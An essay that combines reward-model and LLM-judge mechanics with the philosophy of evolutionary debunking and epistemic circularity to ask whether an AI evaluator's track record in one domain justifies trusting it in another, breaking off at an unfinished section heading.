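# Whether observed success justifies trust in AI evaluators used outside the domain they were trained for

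## What is a learned evaluator, and when is it used outside the domain it was trained for?

A learned evaluator is a trained machine-learning model that outputs a verdict or score on something, such as an answer, a proof or a plan. AI developers use learned evaluators to train other models, to pick the best of several candidate answers and to compare systems, largely because human graders are slow and cost money. The most common kinds are the reward model and the LLM judge. A reward model outputs a score, and developers usually train it on human preferences and then use it to train another model. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the sort of system behind a chatbot, prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs in words.

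A learned evaluator is trained to improve some quantity, called its training objective, which is typically something like agreement with human raters rather than truth itself. When people check its verdicts against right answers, the verdicts may still turn out to be mostly right. People may then conclude that the evaluator works and use it elsewhere. Philosophers have long argued over a similar inference about human minds, which seem to do physics rather well even though natural selection shaped them for survival and reproduction. How far the inference supports relying on an AI evaluator depends a good deal on how such evaluators are made.

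### How a reward model gets its scores

OpenAI described a widely copied recipe in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company hired about 40 contractors to read prompts, many of them sent in by its customers, and rank between four and nine candidate answers to each. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair records which answer the contractor preferred. The reward model starts as a language model. OpenAI removed its last layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the rest to take in a prompt and an answer and return a single number.

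Training fits these numbers to the pairs by means of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a labeler prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose the model scores one answer at 1.5 and another at 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that 73 out of 100 labelers would choose the first answer. Training minimizes the loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeler chose the second. In the second case, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap.

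Only the difference between scores matters. Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and in particular it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

Researchers still use this recipe. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA researchers collected human preferences and trained reward models on them with a scaled version of the same loss, starting from a 70-billion-parameter chat model. They also trained a generative reward model, which is similar to an LLM judge because it writes a critique of the answer before scoring it. This worked only after they switched from the ordinary chat model to one that reasons at length before it responds.

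### Where an LLM judge's verdicts come from

An LLM judge may have had no training in judging. Its developers first pretrained it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes textbooks, worked solutions, book reviews and many arguments. They then used preference training to adjust it to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. A prompt then instructs the model to judge. Lambert's textbook reprints the prompt that researchers wrote for MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. This prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, consider their "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", ignore their order and length, explain its judgment briefly, and finish with a code for the better answer or a tie.

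A language model's written verdict is derived from the probabilities it assigns to possible words. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use these probabilities directly. They ask a model to rate two attempts at a task from 1 to 20, then average all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. An ordinary judge reports only the likeliest rating. Suppose the model puts 60% on 14 and 40% on 18 for attempt A, and 60% on 14 and 40% on 8 for attempt B. An ordinary judge reports 14 for both, which is a tie, but the averages are 15.6 and 11.6, which favour A. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents, ordinary judging produced ties in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues then rescale the averages and use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert them into a probability that one attempt beats the other. This gives a prompted judge the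 same kind of output as a reward model, without any extra training.

### What the training rewards

The Bradley-Terry loss measures how well a model's scores predict labelers' preferences, whether or not the preferred answers are correct. If 70% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the loss is lowest when the model scores the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

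Labelers care about truth and will usually mark down a mistake they notice, so the objective reflects truth to the extent that labelers recognise it and let it decide their preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows how loose this connection can be. OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the model had no single standard of preference to match, let alone a standard of truth.

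Pretraining doesn't target accuracy either. It rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so predicting a popular mistake earns as much reward as predicting a fact that people stated equally often. The prompt has no training objective. Its writer can ask for accuracy, but the request doesn't change the model's weights, and only testing can show whether the verdicts then depend on accuracy.

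Some evaluators are trained on labels that are closer to truth than preferences are. Developers train an outcome reward model on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. The label covers only the final answer, so a solution in which two errors cancel out counts as correct throughout. Catching those errors takes a different kind of model, trained with labels for each step. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM judge with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the ground truth (the right answer, or the best available stand-in) and 0 otherwise. Part of their data came from school mathematics and general-knowledge tests, where the label follows the right answer, so the training rewarded truth on those questions. Another part consisted of chat answers that a second language model had ranked by how well they fitted a requested style. For open-ended questions in their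 own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three other language models as ground truth.

Training improves how well an evaluator's outputs match the labels. When the labels are correct, matching them means being right on the labeled cases, but the training objective does not measure whether the evaluator is right on any others.

### Reliable over which cases?

Reliability is the share of correct verdicts that a process gives over a stated range of cases and conditions, so the same evaluator can be more reliable over one range than another. If cases of type $x$ make up a fraction $w(x)$ of the range, and the evaluator is right on a fraction $c(x)$ of them, its reliability is $\sum_x w(x)\,c(x)$. For example, an evaluator that is right on 95% of algebra problems and 55% of geometry problems has a reliability of 0.91 over an exam that is nine-tenths algebra and one-tenth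 geometry, but 0.59 if those proportions are reversed.

The philosophers Vlerick and Broadbent (2015) treat human faculties this way in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*. They hold that one should assess a particular way of forming beliefs in a particular domain, rather than asking whether the mind is reliable in general. One of their examples is folk physics, the untaught sense of how objects move. People who rely on it are good at predicting where a thrown stone will land, but they also assume that moving objects have a kind of inner push and that rest is their natural state, which Newton's mechanics contradicts. Friction hides the error in everyday life, so a person could use folk physics successfully for decades without running into a case that exposed it.

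A learned evaluator has three domains, which may differ. The training domain is the range of cases its developers trained it on. The tested domain is the range where somebody has compared its verdicts with ground truth, and the results of that comparison are its track record. The domain of use is the range where somebody wants to rely on it. Sometimes all three nearly coincide. For example, OpenAI measured its InstructGPT models on prompts from the same source as the training prompts, though from different customers. When the domains differ, machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, which can occur between training and testing as well as between testing and use.

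In a hypothetical example, a company trains an LLM judge on human preferences between chat answers, mostly recipes, emails and travel advice, with an occasional factual question. Someone then tests it on school mathematics. Experts pick the better solution in each of 200 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 190. Encouraged by this result, a research funder uses the judge to grade proposals for new research. The judge has now been trained, tested and used in three different domains, and even the tested domain lies largely outside the training domain. Nobody has compared its grades for proposals with anything, and it is not obvious what they could be compared with, because a proposal's worth may take ten years to become clear, and may never become clear if the funder rejects it.

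### Evaluators where rules cannot check

Real systems now work in much the same way. Google's Co-Scientist is an AI system that generates research hypotheses and uses an automatic Elo rating to guide improvements to its own output. Elo, a rating method from chess, turns the results of paired contests into scores, using the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) checked the rating by posing questions from GPQA diamond, a very hard set of science questions with known answers, as research goals. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions, though that figure depends on both the system that wrote the answers and the rating that chose among them. New hypotheses have no known answers against which to check the rating.

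*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) uses an LLM reviewer to compare machine-generated hypotheses with the abstracts of published papers, and the resulting Elo difference is a main measure of whether the system has improved. The reported success therefore depends on the evaluator's own judgments. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a panel of human reviewers of research proposals, and finds a correlation of 0.46 between the best AI judge's scores and the panel's.

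The larger pressure to use evaluators outside their domain comes from training. Developers made rapid progress in mathematics and programming by rewarding models for answers that a rule can check, and they want to do the same in other areas. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey these attempts in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Learned evaluators already supply the reward for creative writing, medical conversations with simulated patients, and mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Yang, Fu and colleagues note that the scores "remain proxies for the intended objective", meaning that they measure something that accompanies the property of interest in some cases but can fail to in others. They also expect direct human checking to become more expensive as the work gets longer, and to require a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty. If they are right, people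 will rely on evaluators most for the tasks where they are least able to check them.

### The argument from success

The case for trusting such an evaluator usually goes unstated. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Training did not reward the evaluator for true verdicts as such, so its origin gives no assurance that its verdicts are true.
2. People have tested its verdicts against the right answers, and the verdicts were mostly right.
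3. So the evaluator is reliable.
4. So people may rely on it in the new domain.

Step 2 is an observation, and few would dispute it for the chat judge, because experts can verify school mathematics. The other steps are all contested.

Some critics of Step 1 think the evaluator's origin is a reason to distrust it, and not merely a lack of assurance. They rely on a debunking argument, according to which a belief loses its support if whatever produced it was insensitive to the truth. Other critics think Step 1 is too sceptical. Vlerick and Broadbent accept the view that minds contribute to survival by tracking the truth, at least about everyday matters. A defender of the chat judge could make a similar point about raters, who do favour correct answers when they can tell which ones are correct.

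The move from 2 to 3 depends on whether the source of the right answers is trustworthy and on how much a finite run of successes can prove. It also leaves out the range over which the chat judge was tested. The 190 agreements out of 200 support only the claim that the judge is reliable on school mathematics problems like those in the test. Step 3 calls the judge "reliable" without stating this limit, and step 4 needs it to be reliable over a different range.

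Step 4 therefore needs a further premise, that an evaluator which is reliable in the tested domain is reliable in the domain of use as well. Vlerick and Broadbent examine an argument of exactly this form about people. It starts from the premise that our faculties track the truth in everyday matters, adds that faculties which do so will also track it in science, and concludes that scientific beliefs track the truth. They call the manoeuvre domain-switching and reject it, while allowing that it might work between domains with strong logical links. (They do think science can earn trust, by tests within science.)

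Others are more hopeful about the same approach. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog presents Carl Shulman's proposal to build several advanced AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust its answers to philosophical questions, which nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog grants that good reasoning in one domain may not be good reasoning in the other, but observes that people seem to know some philosophy even though they did not evolve to do it.

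A defender of the chat judge can point out that mathematics was also largely outside its training range, so at least one transfer has already succeeded. How strongly this supports using the judge on research proposals depends on why it succeeded. The judge may have a general ability to detect faulty reasoning, which would be useful on a proposal. Or its pretraining may have included so many worked solutions to school problems that it recognizes correct ones by their resemblance to those, which wouldn't help with a proposal for research that no one has done yet. The result of 190 out of 200 can't show which explanation is right, because we would expect it under either.

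## Does it count against a process that it was never built to track truth?

A process tracks the truth when it gives a verdict because the verdict is true, and would have given a different one if the facts had been different. Nobody built the chat judge to do this. Philosophers have examined in detail whether this kind of origin is a reason to distrust human minds.

### Darwin's doubt

Charles Darwin, in *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, praised Graham's book *The Creed of Science* but disputed its claim that natural laws imply a purpose. He shared Graham's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, but admitted that he always had a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals are at all trustworthy. Graham, in *From William Graham* (1881), answered that he could think of many arguments against human intuitions but utterly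 failed to see the force of this one.

Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, went through the correspondence and the autobiography and found that Darwin's doubt was narrower than people often suggest when they quote the letter. It concerned abstruse questions of metaphysics and theology, and beliefs that people reach by intuition rather than by reasoning from evidence. In 1860 Darwin had told the botanist Asa Gray that such questions were too profound for the human intellect, and that a dog "might as well speculate on the mind of Newton". A dog that can't do that can still find its food. Darwin's doubt was therefore about using a mind outside the domain that shaped it.

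### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga extended the doubt to every belief. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, combines two claims: naturalism (N), which denies that there is a God or anything like God, and evolution (E), the claim that human faculties arose in the way current biology describes. He has no quarrel with E alone, since he thinks God could have guided the process. His question is how likely the two claims together make R, the claim that our faculties are reliable, in the sense that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true. (He adds in a note that this definition is rough. A thermometer stuck at 72 degrees isn't reliable even in a city where it is nearly always 72 degrees, because what it would read in other weather matters too.)

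The argument has four steps.

1. Given N and E, the probability of R is either low or inscrutable, which means that nobody can say what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N and E and sees this has a defeater for R, that is, a reason to stop believing it.
3. A defeater for R is also a defeater for every belief that the person's faculties produce.
4. Those beliefs include N and E, so nobody who follows the argument can rationally accept both.

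The first step starts from the observation that natural selection acts on animals' behaviour, and on their beliefs only so far as those affect behaviour. Plantinga imagines a population of creatures like us and lists four possibilities. The first is that their beliefs have no effect on their behaviour. The second is that beliefs affect behaviour through their physical properties, as patterns of neurons, while their content (what the beliefs are about) has no effect. In either case selection could not weed out false beliefs, because truth and falsehood belong to content. The third, which he sets aside as very unlikely, is that content affects behaviour in ways that harm the creatures. The fourth is the common-sense view that content affects behaviour in ways that help them.

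Plantinga argues that even on the common-sense view, false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, sees a tiger and needs to run. He will run if he thinks the tiger is dangerous and wants to live, but also if he thinks it is a friendly pussycat, wants to pet it, and believes that running away is the best way to do so. Plantinga adds that such mistakes could be systematic, in reply to the objection that nobody could get through life with all his beliefs muddled this way. If Paul believes that every plant and animal is a witch, and thinks of each as "that witch", then most of his beliefs are false, but he still behaves much like anyone else.

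Writing C for the claim that content affects behaviour in a helpful way, and leaving out the unlikely third possibility, Plantinga gets

$$P(R \mid N\&E) = P(R \mid N\&E\&C)\,P(C \mid N\&E) + P(R \mid N\&E\&\neg C)\,P(\neg C \mid N\&E)$$

He suggests that the probability of R is 0.9 if content matters and 0.2 if it doesn't. He puts the probability that content matters at 0.3, because he finds it very hard to see how the content of a belief could move a muscle if the belief is just a structure in the brain. The overall probability of R is therefore $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.41$.

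Plantinga calls the idea of a real calculation here laughable and says that vague estimates will do, but his estimates are shakier than he allows. In a note he gives equal chances to C, the claim that content matters, and to its denial, and gets a 0.55 probability that our faculties are reliable. Someone who thinks C is 90% likely would get 0.83. He has a second calculation for people who hold that a belief's content is a physical property of the brain. Truth still makes no difference to survival, he says, so each belief has about an even chance of being true, and the probability that three quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is below $10^{-58}$. The probability is that small because he assumes the beliefs are independent. But a person's eyesight affects whether they are right about the chair, the table and the door, so those beliefs tend to be true or false together.

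Plantinga relies on analogies for the second step. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of his instruments unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, so if it reads 30 degrees and you have no other information about the temperature, you shouldn't believe it. In the same way, he thinks, a naturalist should stop trusting her own mind, and she can't restore that trust by having a laboratory test her faculties, because she would need those same faculties to read the report. You, by contrast, could check your thermometer against a neighbour's.

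### What a debunking argument has to establish

Most debunking arguments have a smaller target than Plantinga's. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the form they share, for a person S who believes some claim p:

- *Causal premise.* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
- *Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

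Kahane's plainest example is someone who flips a coin to decide whether there is life on Mars. Once they remember how they formed their belief, they are no longer justified in keeping it, though there may still be life on Mars. Kahane calls the memory of the coin flip an undermining defeater because it removes the support for the belief without supporting the opposite. One can sometimes debunk both sides of a dispute this way.

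The causal premise is hard to establish because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a more gifted musician, and this is no objection to relativity. To count against a belief, an off-track cause has to explain it so fully that it leaves no room for causes that do track the truth. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* uses this point against evolutionary accounts of ethics. If people hold some moral beliefs partly because they recognised good reasons for them, an explanation from natural selection and culture alone is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs.

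### When usefulness depends on truth

The epistemic premise can also be challenged. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, reject it for everyday beliefs about the physical world. They think it is a mistake to ask whether evolution favoured true beliefs or useful ones. Their example is a kind of frog that signals by waving a leg instead of calling. Biologists can sensibly ask whether selection favoured leg-waving because it is quiet or because other frogs can notice it in a noisy place. It was probably the second, since the habit evolved several times in species that live by loud streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether selection favoured leg-waving for being noticeable or for increasing fitness, because being noticeable is how it increases fitness. Wilkins and Griffiths think the same is true of tracking the truth, which they compare to foraging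 efficiently.

They also argue that cognition must have had some such use, because it takes so much energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its oxygen. They ask what benefit could have justified that if not tracking the truth. They think human error is compatible with this view, because accuracy takes energy that an animal could use for other things, and an animal cautious enough to miss fewer predators will raise more false alarms. They expect selection to produce animals that get as much relevant truth as these limits allow, with no more error than that requires.

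This is a good reply to the tiger example. Even the Paul who believes in witches has to know which of them is the tiger, how far away it is and whether it has seen him. His general theory of nature can be quite wrong, but he will not survive long if he loses track of the differences that affect what he should do next. However, the reply gives no reason to expect selection to have made Paul right about anything that made no difference to his ancestors' success.

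Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument from the success of a type of belief to its truth a "Milvian bridge", after the Battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which Christians said Constantine won because his beliefs were true. They think there is a direct bridge for common sense, and they offer an indirect one for science. Our ancestors didn't survive by doing calculus, but scientists justify their methods with data and arguments, which people can examine using faculties that have a direct bridge.

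Wilkins and Griffiths find no link between evolutionary success and truth for moral beliefs, if moral claims describe facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Biologists explain the moral sense by the advantages of social behaviour, and the explanation works equally well whether or not there are such facts. Darwin supposed that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher can avoid the problem by denying that moral claims describe facts of this kind. Wilkins and Griffiths think few religious believers would accept the same solution for religion, where the leading explanations appeal to things like group solidarity or a habit of seeing an agent behind every noise. They don't conclude that the beliefs are false, and any independent reasons for holding them still count.

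Whether success is connected to truth can depend on what one already believes the facts are. Van Eyghen and Bennett disagree about religion in a joint article. Van Eyghen argues that if there is a spiritual environment, true beliefs would help people deal with it, much as true beliefs about cliffs help them deal with cliffs. Bennett denies that evolutionary success is connected to truth in this way. Both agree that beliefs which evolved for some other benefit are not necessarily more likely to be false.

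### No assurance, or evidence of error?

In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova bases her reply to debunkers on this last point. She calls a process off-track if it is directed at something other than truth, and such a process can still be reliable if its target correlates with truth. Selection favoured beliefs about tigers that kept people alive, and those beliefs were generally true. To show that moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken, a debunker therefore needs an additional premise, which Vavova calls Gap, that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones.

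She then asks how anybody could know that Gap is true. You can't judge how likely it is that two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing if you know nothing about what is in either. Likewise, a debunker who forbids all assumptions about right and wrong can't say that moral truth differs from what helped our ancestors. If the debunker allows some, such as that pain is bad, people can use them to find out which of their evolved beliefs are sound and correct the others. Vavova concludes that the argument doesn't lead to moral scepticism in either case.

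Vavova distinguishes between lacking a reason to think one is right and having a reason to think one is wrong. The debunker may object that we still have no reason to think our moral beliefs are right, but that is only the first of these. Anyone who demands proof that a belief is reliable before trusting it, and forbids the use of whatever is in question, will end up doubting everything, and that doubt does not depend on any claim about evolution. The debunker promised a reason to think we are wrong, more like an optometrist's report that one's colour vision is faulty.

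Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, defends the debunkers by arguing that beliefs should answer to evidence about one's own accuracy. In Koon's example, Alex learns that a colleague has put a drug in his coffee which makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He can't reasonably argue that the geese are really there and so he must be fine. Koon holds that once there is evidence against a faculty, one has to set its outputs aside and judge its reliability on independent evidence. This applies only where the independent evidence, on balance, suggests unreliability, so it doesn't lead to doubting everything. People can't prove that their senses work without relying on them, but they have no independent reason to think their senses don't work.

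Koon then describes a case in which origin alone provides such a reason. A physicist hands Pete a box that clicks and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. Pete calls the manufacturer and learns that the box is a defective metronome. He should now stop believing that it detects the fields, although he still has no idea what they are. Koon explains this by arguing that things made or selected for one job are useless for most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. Koon says the principle extends to scientific instruments and other information-gathering devices, which seem to include learned evaluators.

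The metronome does show that someone can lose confidence in a device while knowing nothing about its supposed subject. But Koon's generalisation is about a process given a job at random, and people seldom choose jobs that way. If Pete learned that his kitchen timer was designed as a stopwatch for athletes, he would have no reason to stop timing eggs with it. How much an origin counts against a process depends on how closely the old job resembles the new one, and judging that requires knowing something about both, as Vavova insists. Koon accepts that more specific knowledge can make origin irrelevant. Bark evolved to protect trees, so a piece of bark seems unlikely to cure a headache until one learns that it comes from a willow and contains the compound from which chemists derived aspirin. In the moral case, Koon's rule excludes nearly all such knowledge. Koon concedes that this rule is the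 least secure part of the argument, and some philosophers would let people weigh the suspect outputs together with everything else they know.

If Vavova is right about all of this, moral beliefs have survived one attack, but as she says, nobody has shown that they are mostly true. Answering the sceptic is a separate task from supporting the beliefs of a particular domain. Wilkins and Griffiths try to support common-sense beliefs, and Vlerick and Broadbent try to support scientific ones by a different route.

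The distinction matters more for machines than for people. Nobody can suspend every moral belief while waiting for a proof, so it is reasonable to let people keep theirs until someone produces evidence of error. But a research funder deciding whether to use the chat judge already has human reviewers, or can find some, so a lack of assurance may be reason enough to hold off.

### What raters liked

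The chat judge rates one research proposal above another. A debunker could argue that raters' preferences explain this verdict but do not track the merit of research, so the verdict gives no one a justified belief about which proposal is better.

The first premise is too simple, since raters mark down the mistakes they notice. When someone who has baked bread rejects a recipe that leaves out the yeast, the judge learns from that choice, so the truth about bread partly shapes its verdicts. Many of the people who wrote its pretraining data also knew their subjects. The premise is closer to true for research proposals. The raters saw few if any, and most of them could not have told whether an experiment would work. Pretraining may still have given the judge something useful, much as common sense is useful to scientists. But scientists check each new method before they rely on it, and nobody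 has checked how well the judge evaluates proposals.

To show that the judge is wrong, the argument would need a version of Gap, the claim that the answers people prefer differ from the correct ones. Experts can test this claim because they can find out which answers are correct without asking the judge. They found only a small gap on school mathematics, but no one knows how large it is on proposals. The judge's origin doesn't show that its verdicts on proposals are mostly false. If it did, the funder could get mostly correct verdicts by reversing them all.

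Whether the argument undermines trust in the judge depends on what the trust is based on. If the funder trusts the judge because its written explanations sound expert, the argument succeeds. Preference training rewards answers that people like, so one would expect the explanations to sound convincing whether or not the verdicts were right. The mathematics result is better support. Koon would compare it to reading, a skill too recent for selection to have shaped, which people can confirm by writing a message and asking a friend what it says. The experts' agreement confirms the judge's verdicts on mathematics in a similar way. Unlike Plantinga's doubt, which applies to everyone who tries to answer it, the doubt about the judge doesn't apply to the experts. Nothing has yet confirmed the judge's verdicts on proposals, and its origin leaves open whether they are reliable.

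### What people can learn from an evaluator's origin

Even if we can't settle whether the judge is reliable on a given kind of case, we can estimate how likely it is, and Plantinga's formula is a sensible way to do so, whatever its merits against naturalism. Let T be the claim that, for that kind of case, raters could recognise the better answer and usually preferred it for that reason. Suppose the judge has a 0.9 probability of being reliable if T is true and 0.2 if it is false. For everyday questions about food and travel, we might give T a probability of 0.8, which makes the judge's probability of being reliable 0.76. For research proposals, we might give T only 0.1, which makes it 0.27. I have no better basis for these numbers than Plantinga had for his, but we should clearly start with different probabilities for the same judge on different kinds of case.

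Direct evidence can outweigh a starting probability. If experts had checked the judge's verdicts on a few hundred proposals and found nearly all of them right, its history with recipes would hardly matter. With less direct evidence, the final estimate depends more on the starting probability.

Knowing what a process was selected for also suggests what mistakes it will make. Birds sometimes take a harmless bird overhead for a hawk, and Wilkins and Griffiths expect such errors, because a needless dive for cover harms a bird much less than missing a real hawk. Training did not penalize the judge for flaws that no labeler noticed. The judge will therefore probably miss the flaws that an ordinary reader would miss, such as an experiment with no proper control group, and mark down sound proposals that are dull or hard to follow. This guess from the judge's history may be wrong, but the funder can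 test it without waiting ten years to see which research succeeds. An expert could take a sound proposal, make a copy with a serious hidden flaw and better prose, and see which version the judge rates higher.

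## Can a track record show that an opaque process is reliable without assuming it?

An expert who hides a flaw in one copy of a research proposal knows which copy is worse before the judge rates either. People seldom know the right answer in advance when they test their own faculties. For example, a person checking whether her eyesight is reliable must compare what she sees with what is there, which she mostly learns by looking.

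### Roxanne's petrol gauge

The philosopher William Alston thought that every basic source of belief has this problem, including memory, introspection and reasoning. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, anyone who argues that such a source is reliable will at some point use a premise that came from the same source. Philosophers call this epistemic circularity, and it affects even the simplest argument available, which is to count past successes. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* sets out that argument for perception, using a large and varied set of beliefs about a person's surroundings. In outline:

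1. Her perceptual experiences indicated that certain things were so.
2. Those things were so.
3. Her experiences were therefore accurate on those occasions.
4. Her perception is therefore reliable in general.

The problem with the argument is how she came to know the second premise, not that the conclusion is among the premises, as in ordinary question-begging. Patrick Bondy imagines reading Descartes and starting to wonder whether his eyesight is reliable. He looks around his apartment and forms the beliefs that there are books on the shelf and a sofa beside him. He reflects that these beliefs are true and infers that his eyesight is reliable, but he used that same eyesight to check them.

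For Alston, a source is reliable if it gives mostly true beliefs in the sorts of situations people normally meet, even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon. He regarded a track record under normal conditions as strong evidence of such reliability. He also held that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. If a person's eyesight is in fact reliable, she is justified in believing that the sofa she sees is there, whether or not she has ever wondered about her eyesight, and she may use that belief as a premise in arguing that her eyesight is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that this view has more serious drawbacks than even Alston thought.

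An example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel shows what might go wrong. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable petrol gauge, although she has never checked it and knows nothing about how well it works. When the needle is at F, she believes that the tank is full. She also notices the reading itself, and reasons that the gauge read F and the tank was full, so the gauge was right. She does the same at half and at a quarter, and after a few weeks of unbroken success she concludes that her gauge is reliable.

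Nobody would say she has found this out. Yet her gauge and her eyesight are both reliable, so anyone who thinks a reliable process is enough to justify a belief seems bound to approve every step. Vogel meant the case as an objection to this view, called reliabilism. If the needle had been stuck at F, Roxanne would still have believed the tank was full and counted another success each time she looked, until the engine died.

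### A test that could have gone badly

Peter Lipton, whose work Vlerick and Broadbent build on, asked whether the past success of induction is any reason to keep trusting it. He argued that to call a method reliable is to make a hypothesis about the physical world, namely that the method's outputs correlate with the facts. If scientists can learn by induction that metals expand when heated, they can also learn by induction that thermometers work.

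Whether a track record shows that a process is reliable depends on how the process was tested. Someone who assessed a thermometer by looking up its own earlier readings would find practically no errors, however bad the instrument was. Lipton calls this kind of assessment self-certifying, because using the method guarantees that the method passes. If the tester instead compared the readings with those of independent thermometers, a faulty instrument would probably produce a discrepancy. Lipton's condition for a worthwhile test is that "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed". Roxanne's procedure doesn't meet this condition, and neither does Bondy's, although he could improve his by sitting down on the sofa.

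The condition doesn't rule out all circularity. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises or in whatever supports them. It is rule-circular if it uses the method it recommends. Vlerick and Broadbent agree with Lipton that a rule-circular argument can be respectable because it can fail. For example, psychologists used ordinary human reasoning to study human reasoning and found that people make systematic mistakes about probability and logic.

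Defenders of scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true, often rely on inference to the best explanation and defend it by using it, which makes their argument rule-circular. Inference to the best explanation is the practice of believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Golemon and Graber (2021), in *On the Difficulty of the Evolutionary Debunking of Scientific Realism*, consider the objection that this practice assumes that facts generally have explanations, and that people believe this only because of an intuition that evolution need not have made true. They reply that experience supports the assumption, since there were explanations for why the glass broke, the tree fell over and the leaves changed colour.

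Golemon and Graber mention two possible reasons for thinking that the explanations were true. One is that each was the best explanation. This is uncomfortably close to Roxanne's procedure, since people who accept the best explanation they can find for everything will hardly ever record a fact that lacks one. The other is that the explanations proved useful in practice, which is a test they could have failed. A gardener who blames a fungus for the fallen tree can treat the remaining trees, and they may fall over anyway. Golemon and Graber admit that the defence may still be viciously circular, but add that if it is, the dominant forms of realism were already in trouble, regardless of evolution.

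### Humean Bootstrapping

Vlerick and Broadbent use Lipton's condition to support scientific beliefs, a strategy they call Humean Bootstrapping. The name is a little unfortunate, because epistemologists also call Roxanne's mistake "bootstrapping". The strategy is Humean because it starts from David Hume's point that people cannot help using certain methods. They have to assume that their faculties are at least good enough to use in a test. They then choose one faculty and one domain, look for evidence that would reveal the faculty's mistakes there, and raise or lower their confidence according to what they find.

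This procedure does not appeal to where the faculty came from. Vlerick and Broadbent think such an appeal would be useless for defending science, even if it were sound. The premise that evolution made our faculties track the truth needs support from evolutionary biology, so anyone who accepts it already trusts science, and anyone who doubts science will doubt the premise too. The argument should therefore change nobody's confidence in science. A test of a particular faculty can change people's confidence because its result can surprise them.

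Their evolutionary story is meant to explain how creatures with built-in intuitions about objects and animals could ever discover that those intuitions are wrong. They tentatively suggest that people evolved an ability to override such intuitions, partly by applying ideas from one area to another. When physicists began to measure things, for example, they could reason about moving bodies using the principles of number and set aside the intuition that bodies act only by contact. Even if this story is false, physics is no less justified, because its justification depends on how well physicists' methods stand up to testing.

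Vlerick and Broadbent acknowledge that the strategy may not persuade a sceptic who refuses to grant human faculties any reliability at the outset. It offers further reasons to people who already trust their faculties to some extent. It therefore wouldn't help Plantinga's naturalist, who supposedly has a reason to distrust her whole mind, and Vlerick and Broadbent leave her case to other philosophers. This limitation hardly matters for someone testing an AI evaluator, because doubts about the evaluator don't extend to the experts who check it.

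A more serious difficulty is that "you would have noticed" is itself a claim about the world, and it can be false without anyone realising. By Lipton's test, someone who has thrown stones for forty years has good evidence that her predictions are accurate, because otherwise she would have kept missing. But the same record gives her no evidence for the inner push of folk physics, because she would have hit just as many targets if no such push existed.

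### Which checks on a judge could expose an error?

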